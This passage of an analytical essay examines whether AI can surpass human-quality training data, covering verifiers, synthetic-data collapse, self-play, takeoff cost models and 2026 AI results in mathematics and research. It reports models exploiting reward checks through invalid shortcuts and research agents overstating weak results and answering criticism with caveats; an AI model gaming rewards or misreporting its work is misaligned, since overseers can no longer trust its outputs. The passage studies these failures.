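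Ord had to work from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and mostly from scores on one exam. He also assumed that the training methods would stay about equally efficient. The AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for his view that RL helps largely by enabling longer reasoning, because the RL-trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's. But both models had the same maximum answer length, and the base model didn't make good use of the length it was allowed.

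Several replies disputed Ord's premise that training on more text had stopped making models much more useful. One commenter noted that GPT-4.5 had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of software repair. Ord answered that a model's prediction error can keep falling without the model becoming more useful. If developers had only Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, he said, the model would keep getting better at predicting nursery rhymes. This answer doesn't affect his RL estimate, which the commenters mostly didn't address. Models have improved a lot since he wrote, but companies rarely publish how much RL they use, so we can't tell from the improvement whether his three-for-ten estimate still holds.

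### When there is nothing to check against

Reinforcement learning depends on the verifier, and verifiers are best in mathematics and programming. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. But someone still has to translate the problem into the checker's language, and if they make a mistake, the model may prove a different statement from the one intended. Software tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a program can pass all of them and still fail when, for example, two customers place an order at the same moment.

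Developers can write a rubric for an essay or a legal brief, listing qualities that each earn points. A brief might earn points for citing the controlling case, answering the other side's best argument and staying within the page limit. Rubrics allow partial credit, but they reward only what the developers thought to list, so a brief with a new and better argument may score no higher than a competent ordinary one.

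Another option is a learned judge, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward can then bring back the human-level limit, since the judge may reproduce people's misconceptions. But the limit may be higher than before, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. You can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write one. Once nobody can tell which of two business plans is better, though, more of the same ratings won't help the model write better plans.

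Developers could wait to see which plan makes more money. Even if that took only a year, a single result would reflect luck as well as the quality of the plan. GRPO also compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, but a company can't launch a product eight times in the same market. A simulation would allow repeated attempts, but the model would learn to succeed in the simulation, which may differ from the real market.

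Whatever the reward, a model may learn to earn it without doing what the developers wanted. When Clay and colleagues trained a model to produce a quotation from a film, they rewarded any answer that contained it, with a penalty for length so that the model couldn't ramble until the right words appeared. They then tried giving partial credit for close answers. This helped a model that had rarely produced the quotation, but a model that had already learned it did worse than with pass/fail rewards, probably because near misses also earned some reward.

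Abdulsalam and colleagues rewarded their string-shortening model for ending on the right letter in the right format, without checking the steps in between, so the model could have reached that letter by inventing rules. Most of its shortcuts were invalid with rejection fine-tuning, but few were with GRPO, because invalid shortcuts also turned up often in failed attempts. The researchers could measure this because they had a complete list of valid rules, which doesn't exist for legal reasoning.

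Some RL gains may also come more from better formatting than from better reasoning. In maths training, a program typically looks for the final answer inside a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark, because it had already been solving some problems but writing the answers in the wrong place.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

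Even if Dearnaley is right that too few fields allow reliable checking, models that practise mathematics might also get better at law. The experiments above measure transfer only between checkable tasks, and even that transfer is uneven.

Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising with rotating containers and rotating objects separately, the models could handle some problems where both rotated. They also did better on harder versions of familiar problems, though the improvement shrank as the difficulty increased. They did worst when a problem called for a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a ball's starting position would make it repeat the same path forever.

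In one experiment by Clay and colleagues, the damage from RL stayed mostly within the subject used for training. They gave the model OLMo 3 random rewards on 100 maths prompts, and its score on school-level maths fell from 86% to about 32%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its ability to follow instructions barely changed. Useful training might spread further than damage does, especially if it covers many subjects, but this result is a reason not to assume that it will.

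Habits such as checking for an overlooked possibility may carry over from mathematics to law or business, if anything does. The failed attempts to force the word "Wait" suggest that such habits help only when the model uses them at the right time. In mathematics, the model learned that timing through reward, because attempts with a well-timed check reached the right answer more often. Lawyers learn when to doubt an argument partly by losing cases, and a model trained on mathematics may not detect when a legal argument needs checking.

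## Can models write better training data than people, and at what cost?

A model that can't tell immediately when a legal argument needs checking might still write a better brief if it had a day instead of a minute. It could draft ten versions, look up every case it cites, argue the other side and keep the draft that holds up best. Developers could then train a new model on thousands of these briefs. If some were better than anything lawyers have written, developers would have better-than-human training text, which nobody has now.

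Researchers call this method amplification and distillation. Amplification means spending extra computation to get better answers than a model gives right away, and distillation means training a model to give those answers directly.

### What makes the loop climb or stall

One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The model gets a set of problems, with extra time, tools or many attempts at each.
2. A verifier, a vote or a judge picks out the best answers.
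3. Developers train a model to give those answers directly.
4. The new model gets harder problems and the same extra help, and the loop repeats.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its own searches. Before each move, it explored many possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the move that this search favoured. The improved network then guided a better search. A commenter under *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* suggested that, similarly, once an agent can write mathematical proofs, developers can train it to reach them in fewer steps.

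A loop can improve a model in every round and still not get it very far. If the first round adds 10 points to the model's score, the second adds 5, and the gains keep halving, they will never total more than 20 points. If every round adds 10, the score can rise without limit. Cotton-Barratt thought the important question was whether more thinking time keeps improving the answers more or less indefinitely. He thought it probably does for humanity as a whole, since people can build on centuries of earlier thought, but probably didn't for the language models of 2023.

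Distillation can also fail. A model with enough time can factor a 20-digit number by trying one divisor after another, but training on the result won't teach its successor to factor such numbers immediately. Distillation should work better when the model used the extra time to find something that a better-trained model could have noticed sooner, such as which line of argument was worth pursuing.

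The loop also depends heavily on how well it selects answers. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the model's answers are right, and a checker accepts a fraction $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, $q = p$, so the new training data is no more accurate than the model's own answers. The table shows $q$ for two checkers that accept every right answer.

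| Model's answers that are right | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 0.01% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 91% |

The weaker checker works well while the model gets 30% of answers right. As the loop moves on to harder problems, right answers become rarer, until most of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. A proof checker can easily be accurate enough to prevent this, but a person or model judging a legal brief probably can't.

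### What happens when models train on their own text

Much of the worry about synthetic (model-generated) data comes from research on *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term for a decline in performance as developers train each generation of models on more and more text from earlier ones. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that training indiscriminately on such text irreversibly damaged the models. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events vanished from the models' output and their behaviour became much narrower.

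Bad luck in sampling can cause this. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual illness, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the illness. If none does, and the developers have thrown away the original text, neither the successor nor any later model can learn about the illness.

Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it. A simple example shows why. Imagine fitting a straight line to noisy measurements, using the line to generate new noisy measurements, and fitting again. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds about the same squared error, so 20 rounds produce about 20 times the error of one. If the batches accumulate, the newest batch in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data. It moves the line about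 $1/i$ as far and adds about $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total is then

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < 1.65$$

however many rounds there are. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

*Context Collapse* also describes a more pessimistic result from 2024, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its dataset grew. This is compatible with the finding about accumulation, because keeping the human text can stop models from getting steadily worse even if adding more synthetic text doesn't make them better.

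Selecting which synthetic data to train on can help with model collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data was much more useful than unverified data, and in some settings more useful than the full human-written dataset. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to check synthetic data before training on it, but a weak argument against using it at all.

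### Models that write their own problems

A loop that runs for a long time also needs new problems. In self-play for language models, one copy of a model (the Questioner) writes problems and another (the Solver) solves them. R-Zero, a method from 2025, does this without any outside check. The Solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The Questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, because such problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

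*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on maths problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4, then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6% after the peak. The average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4, as the model lost methods it had once had. All six self-training methods in the study showed a similar rise and fall.

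To see when the loop ran out of new material, the researchers trained a very small model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how well it predicted the next round's. By round 3, it predicted the new material about as well as the old, so the loop was mostly repeating itself. Accuracy peaked in round 4. The researchers' method gives more weight to unfamiliar material and stops when little of it is left. It raised the Qwen model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6% to 53.6%. Adding outside problems similar to those the model got wrong raised the score to 55.7%.

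*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a similar rise and collapse even when a model keeps training on a fixed set of problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study in which collapse was the default unless developers controlled what entered the training data and tied the reward to something real.

Self-play can stall even with a perfect checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They argue that long self-play runs stall because the problem-writer learns to produce needlessly complicated problems, which earn it reward but teach the solver nothing useful. So they had the model also act as a Guide, which scored each new problem on how natural it was and how relevant to target problems the solver hadn't yet solved.

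With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving long after R-Zero had begun to decline. After 200 rounds, it had solved more problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had generated 6.3 million attempts during training. Still, the result is strong evidence that a model can improve for a long time on problems and proofs it writes itself, if it has a reliable checker and well-chosen problems.

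Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, studied when this can continue. They treat theorems as a network in which related theorems are linked. If the network is well connected, a problem-writer that follows links at random gives the prover enough practice for the number of proved theorems to grow exponentially. But the number of theorems can grow without any gain in mathematical ability, since anyone can make a new theorem from an old equation by adding 1 to both sides. Chen and Li try to address this by having the problem-writer favour theorems that differ from one another.

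Selection can also narrow the search too early. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that a loop can reinforce its early successes so strongly that it stops producing attempts that would eventually have led to discoveries. Continuing to draw some attempts from a fixed starting distribution, such as the original model, can prevent this, much as keeping human text in the training data protects against collapse.

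Outside mathematics, *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks such as research and writing, without human-written prompts or a stronger model as judge. It reports that the gains carry over to other open-ended tasks. This is some evidence that self-play can work without checkable answers, but a model can get better at writing reports and still be much worse than the best human writers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out that a model's ability to judge answers is limited by its own competence.

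Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, trained models from scratch without any human text. One model wrote short computer programs, and another learned to predict the programs' output. The researchers rewarded output that pushed the second model in the direction it had recently been learning. Rewarding programs only for being hard to predict would have favored random output, which teaches nothing.

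They then tested the second model on human text, images, speech and DNA. Its predictions improved as the researchers spent more computation on self-play. It had never trained on any of these kinds of data, though the researchers did use some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Programs chosen at random from a fixed distribution helped much less. A model trained this way can learn general prediction skills, such as recognizing repetition, but self-play can't teach it facts such as the date of a battle or the side effects of a drug.

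### What would the next corpus cost?

Cotton-Barratt estimated the cost of using a model to write better training text for its successor. He assumed GPT-4 had trained on a petabyte of text and calculated that having GPT-4 write that much would cost roughly $10 billion at the prices of the time. At four characters per token, a petabyte is 250 trillion tokens, so the price works out to about $40 per million tokens.

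He then lowered this number because developers might need to replace only a small part of the corpus, which could cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, and because their own costs would be lower than the prices they charged. But better text would require much more thinking per sentence, and greater demand could make computing more expensive. He guessed that each upgrade would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Either of his two largest adjustments could change the estimate by about a factor of 1,000, which is as wide as that range.

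AI companies can already afford the lower end of Cotton-Barratt's cost estimate. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, their spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, and each probably spends billions more generating data internally. Cotton-Barratt guessed that each upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, though he was very unsure. He called this the slow and boring path to superintelligence, but thought it might deliver centuries of such progress in a year once it worked well. His cost estimate therefore does little to support the case for a slow takeoff.

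Dearnaley expects the cost to rise at every step. He argues that an agent $k$ times as smart needs a model at least $k$ times as large, so each token it writes costs $k$ times as much. A larger model also needs more training text, which he takes to be $k$ times as much. The cost of the new corpus therefore rises by

$$k \times k = k^2$$

His example goes from an IQ of 100, roughly the level of the existing internet, to 240, his generous limit on how far a model could extrapolate from human text. This makes $k = 2.4$, so the new corpus would cost $2.4^2$, or about 5.8, times as much as having a model write the existing internet. Two more increases by the same factor would raise this to 33 and then 191 times. If having a model write the existing internet costs $10 billion, Cotton-Barratt's figure, the three new corpora would cost about $58 billion, $330 billion and $1.9 trillion. Developers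 got the existing internet almost free because people had already written it.

The effect on speed depends on how fast computing power grows. If each step needs 5.8 times as much computation as the one before, and computing power grows by a factor of 2.4 per step, each step takes about 2.4 times as long as the last (5.8 / 2.4). A first step of one year would be followed by steps of 2.4 and 5.8 years. If computing power instead grows tenfold per step, each step takes 58% as long as the last.

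Dearnaley admits that computing power would probably grow fast enough at first to outweigh the rising cost. He gets a slowdown by assuming that hardware later approaches physical limits, and says he chose its growth rate to produce an interesting result. By his own account, the rising cost might not slow progress until AI was well past human level. It would do so sooner if AI software improved quickly while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

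### Problems with the numbers

You can't multiply IQs the way Dearnaley does. Psychologists chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15, so an IQ of 240 is 9.3 standard deviations above average. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 1,433, or 2.9 times the average, and by the same method the new corpus would cost 8.2 times as much instead of 5.8. The scale also has no real meaning that far up. On a normal curve, only about one person in 75 billion would score above 200, so nobody could calibrate a test for 240.

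The argument makes more sense if $k$ measures the model's size. The arithmetic then works, but it no longer shows how much smarter the larger model would be. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. If each comparable improvement required another hundredfold increase, $k$ would be 100 and $k^2$ would be 10,000, so Dearnaley's example would greatly understate the cost. Dearnaley himself suspected that size would have to grow faster than he had assumed.

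For the second $k$, Dearnaley relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this law, the best model for a given amount of training computation has about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so model size and text grow in proportion as computation increases. But DeepMind measured this on models trained from scratch on human text. A company that already has a good model can keep its human text and add a smaller amount of better text. Developers also often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

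A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection, arguing that special training data could give a model much better probabilistic reasoning than people of similar intelligence have. Dearnaley agreed that small datasets can add narrow skills or bring out abilities a model already has. He thought making a model much smarter in general takes about as much data as its original training, but acknowledged that nobody had proved this. Theorem proving is also a narrow skill, so the theorem-proving result doesn't settle whether he is right.

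The commenter who had imagined people thinking 10,000 times as fast argued that fast AI researchers slightly better than human ones could soon build machines that learn from as little text as people do. Dearnaley's calculation would then need new starting numbers. Dearnaley had argued in the post that a new design would have a similar problem, because a smarter mind needs more knowledge from minds as smart as itself. He guessed that the cost would rise by a factor of between $k^2$ and $k^3$, or 5.8 to 13.8 for $k = 2.4$. He has little evidence for those exponents, and the commenter hasn't shown that the new design would be easy to find.

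The same commenter suggested getting better data from narrow superhuman systems. For example, an AI of roughly human ability could build a superhuman theorem prover and use its output to train a general model. That model might then understand textbooks and papers that had been too hard for it. Dearnaley granted that his argument would fail if a fixed level of general intelligence plus a growing set of narrow skills were enough for runaway progress.

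His later proviso about fields where work is easy to check is consistent with this. He listed mathematics, perhaps coding, and physical actions in simulated environments. He thought we might get AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 long before AI scientists of the same ability, because checking that scientific research is correct and valuable takes much longer. The 2026 results in theorem proving fit this view well. But the proviso also exempts much of the work of improving AI, because much of it is programming and mathematics.

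### The human-quality ceiling

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI software while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. Progress would then depend partly on better training data. Forethought expects this data to get harder to produce beyond the *human-quality ceiling*, its term for roughly the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and the things those experts have built. A demonstration by a good undergraduate is below this ceiling, and one by a superintelligence would be above it.

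Developers can pay people to demonstrate skills they already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. When nobody has the skill yet, an AI has to spend a lot of time and computation working out each demonstration. Forethought still expects the quality of training data to keep rising, because people and models can often set and check problems that they can't solve.

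It also describes a *paradigm tax*, the extra difficulty of using techniques no human has written about. Today's models can work with Transformers, the networks behind language models, because they have trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so a few papers about the new technique won't be enough. An AI that matches human researchers at working with Transformers might therefore be worse than they are at working with its own invention.

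AI companies could deal with the tax by generating a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from less data. Either would slow progress. Forethought thinks the ceiling and the tax would probably at most double the length of the explosion, and that neither would stop it from accelerating. Once the human stock of skills runs out, every later step has to do without it, so each should be harder by about the same proportion.

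### Would the handicap stay the same?

Suppose three equal improvements in AI would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months if data were no problem, each taking two-thirds as long as the one before. The table shows how different handicaps would change these times.

| Handicap from data | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% at every step | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
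| None at first, then time multiplied by a further 1.5 at each step | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| None at first, then time doubled again at each step | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months |

A constant handicap delays every step but doesn't stop the acceleration. If the steps kept shrinking forever, they would take 54 months in total instead of 36. If the handicap grows by half at each step, the acceleration disappears, and if it grows faster than that, progress slows down. Dearnaley's cost is a growing handicap, rising by a factor of 5.8 at each step.

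Forethought makes a good case that losing the stock of human data is a one-time setback. Its case that replacing the stock would take the same effort each time is less convincing, because the second batch of better-than-human data has to be better than the first, and may need more attempts, longer thinking and a stricter checker.

A delay of fixed length also slows progress by a larger percentage as the steps get shorter. Suppose each step needs an experiment that takes three months however clever the AI is. The steps would take 15, 11 and 8.3 months instead of 12, 8 and 5.3, which is 25%, 38% and 56% longer, and no step could take less than three months. This matters most in fields such as medicine. It also applies to AI research if every new model needs a long training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as a major obstacle,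 but one that AI companies could plausibly get around.

Training data in many fields has already been getting close to the human-quality ceiling. If AI software is still improving as fast as before in those fields, the ceiling can't matter very much, which is evidence for a small handicap. Forethought adds that if data gradually gets harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past progress already includes that slowdown, and progress might speed up beyond the ceiling. But Forethought thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because making new data is so different from collecting what experts already know.

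The evidence for a growing handicap comes mainly from training loops that check answers poorly. R-Zero stopped improving from its own problems after three rounds, and further rounds made it worse. The theorem prover kept improving for 200 rounds because Lean can check a very hard proof as reliably as an easy one. We can't safely generalise from either result to all of AI research, because some of that work can be tested quickly and some, such as choosing which project deserves a year of effort, can't.

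Companies still depend on people for much of this data. The head of a firm that builds training environments for AI companies told the publication Transformer that human expertise is a severe limit, because there are "only so many" top specialists to hire. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that much of what AI researchers and chip makers know isn't in any dataset. He expected that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, the first months of recordings would fail and developers would need several more attempts. He thought such obstacles could lengthen takeoff by several years.

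The figures of 12, 8 and 5.3 months are assumptions. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses estimates in which, given the need for computing power, better AI software doesn't speed up research enough for progress to accelerate. It proposes experiments to measure how much of the past improvement in AI software came from better data. Researchers could, for instance, train one model with old methods on new data and another with new methods on old data. If the new data accounted for most of the improvement, forecasts that extend the past trend would depend on a supply of human skill that won't last.

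## Where do current systems stand against the best humans?

If developers can make better-than-human training data most easily where a computer can check the answers, AI should surpass the best people in those fields first and stay near or below their level for longer in others. Mathematics is the easiest field to check, and open-ended research is one of the hardest. In 2026, researchers compared AI with strong human performers in both fields and in persuasion, where the only way to check an argument is to try it on someone.

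### Open problems in mathematics

In June 2026, the best mathematicians were still ahead of AI. The top AI scored 6 out of 10 on a test called First Proof, as Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). The problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but hadn't published the proofs, so the human score was bound to be 10 out of 10. A single mathematician attempting all ten would probably have struggled with those outside their speciality.

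A harder test followed that summer. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, picked 68 unsolved conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting. A human proof or disproof of any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, the proof-checking language.

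GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the 68 conjectures, none of which a person had settled before. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. At Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more. The researchers spent over $220,000 in all, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed.

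One of the three was a question from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Suppose you want $n$ positive whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work, since every selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total, and the largest number is then $2^{n-1}$, or half of $2^n$. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 22% of $2^n$. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra proved him wrong by showing that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are sets whose largest number $N$ satisfies

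$$N \le \varepsilon \, 2^n$$

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page by Epoch AI, which ran the test. The page counts solutions from both humans and AI. Many came from an OpenAI release on 6 October. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

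The figure of 4,000 is useful because companies usually announce successes without saying how many problems they tried. If each group settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. This is a very rough estimate, because some groups report only progress on a problem and others may cover several. Many of the proofs have been checked in Lean, but someone still has to read the rest.

### Two million-dollar problems

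In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. Another of the seven is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that they do, at least when an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official problem allows. OpenAI described the model behind the proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

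The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents ran at once for about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 100 billion words, followed by 17 hours of putting the proof through Lean. A mathematician who wrote down 10,000 words of thought a day would need about 27,000 years to produce as much. The result may owe more to the quantity of thinking than to its quality. That explanation is less plausible for the October results that took one agent a few hours' worth of computing.

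The Riemann hypothesis is older and more famous. It is the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. If it is true, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found while working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

Volunteers checked the proof within a day, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, so they used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.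 Five days after the release, researchers at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The Navier–Stokes proof has less independent confirmation. OpenAI published a Lean version, and the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute awards a prize only after a proof has been in print for two years and is generally accepted. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have since claimed a stronger result in which no outside force pushes the fluid. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they posted their 79-page paper without the numerical data that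 a key step depends on, so nobody could fully check it at the time.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the best individual mathematician, or even near what the whole research community has managed, but it only concerns solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems, and that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a question is the right one.

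Current systems also lag behind the best humans at explanation. Alpöge said his code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Lean accepts any valid proof, however ugly. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but the 265-page version from late November still lacked readable proofs of several steps. At the start of December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no human yet fully understood the argument.

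### Whose ideas were they?

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without showing whether people or AI invented the methods it uses. If AI solves problems by applying human methods that people hadn't yet tried on them, it will surpass us only until those methods are exhausted. It could keep surpassing us if it invents its own. The 2026 results include both kinds of solution, and it is often hard to tell them apart.

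Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". It supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Both Alpöge and Claude seem to have been necessary. In September, OpenAI had its agents try all six unsolved Clay problems, including this one, and announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes. That may mean Alpöge's choice of approach mattered a great deal, but OpenAI was using a different model, so the two attempts are only loosely comparable.

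The agents' basic method for Navier–Stokes came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Scientific American reports. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They announced a result the night before OpenAI did. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about theirs. He asked whether the model had trained on their drafts, which they had kept in Codex, but said he wasn't making an accusation.

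OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. The company first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. Outsiders can't check this, because they can't inspect the training data or the records of the run. Even if OpenAI is right, its agents completed a programme that two people had started.

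Other solutions look more original. One model solved an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. According to Physics World, mathematicians had always started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing, but the model took a different route and found a proof less than a page long. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. By contrast, when OpenAI and the company Harmonic said in January that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot.

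A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, but it can still solve an open problem by recombining known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged old ones. Bloom had previously criticised people for using his website to measure AI progress, since many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only routine techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including a conjecture about distances between points, and calls their solution a watershed.

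Adamczewski and Bloom also have some evidence that Astra wasn't just recalling one lucky trick. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, using what appeared on a first look to be three distinct arguments. It proved another in all four attempts, again with three arguments.

Human mathematicians also build mostly on earlier work, so recombining known ideas doesn't count against these proofs. Abreu and colleagues call combining what different experts know "skill generalization," and the proofs are at least strong examples of it. Nobody has yet shown how many also involve skill discovery.

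### Research without an answer key

AI research includes both kinds of task, so it allows a closer comparison than mathematics and persuasion do. If the goal is to improve a number, such as a small language model's training speed, an agent can make a change, check the score and keep whatever works. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks like this, although the teams that ran the agents reported the results themselves.

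To test an agent on the other kind of task, Kirgis and colleagues gave it the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days on each question, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

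The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. But they then showed poor judgement. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

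The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers also raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the lack of a good check can't be the whole explanation, because the agents had a fairly good one and didn't use it well. Training might fix this by rewarding a model for turning a bad review into a better experiment.

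Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on it, compared with the agent's six days. But the agent left some of its budget unspent, which suggests that more time alone wouldn't have helped much. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues published the material they could so other experts can judge it.

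Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues don't put much weight on this. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An AI can also write papers cheaply. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

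### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest apparent exception to the prediction. In its first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which an AI or a person tried to persuade them. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000.

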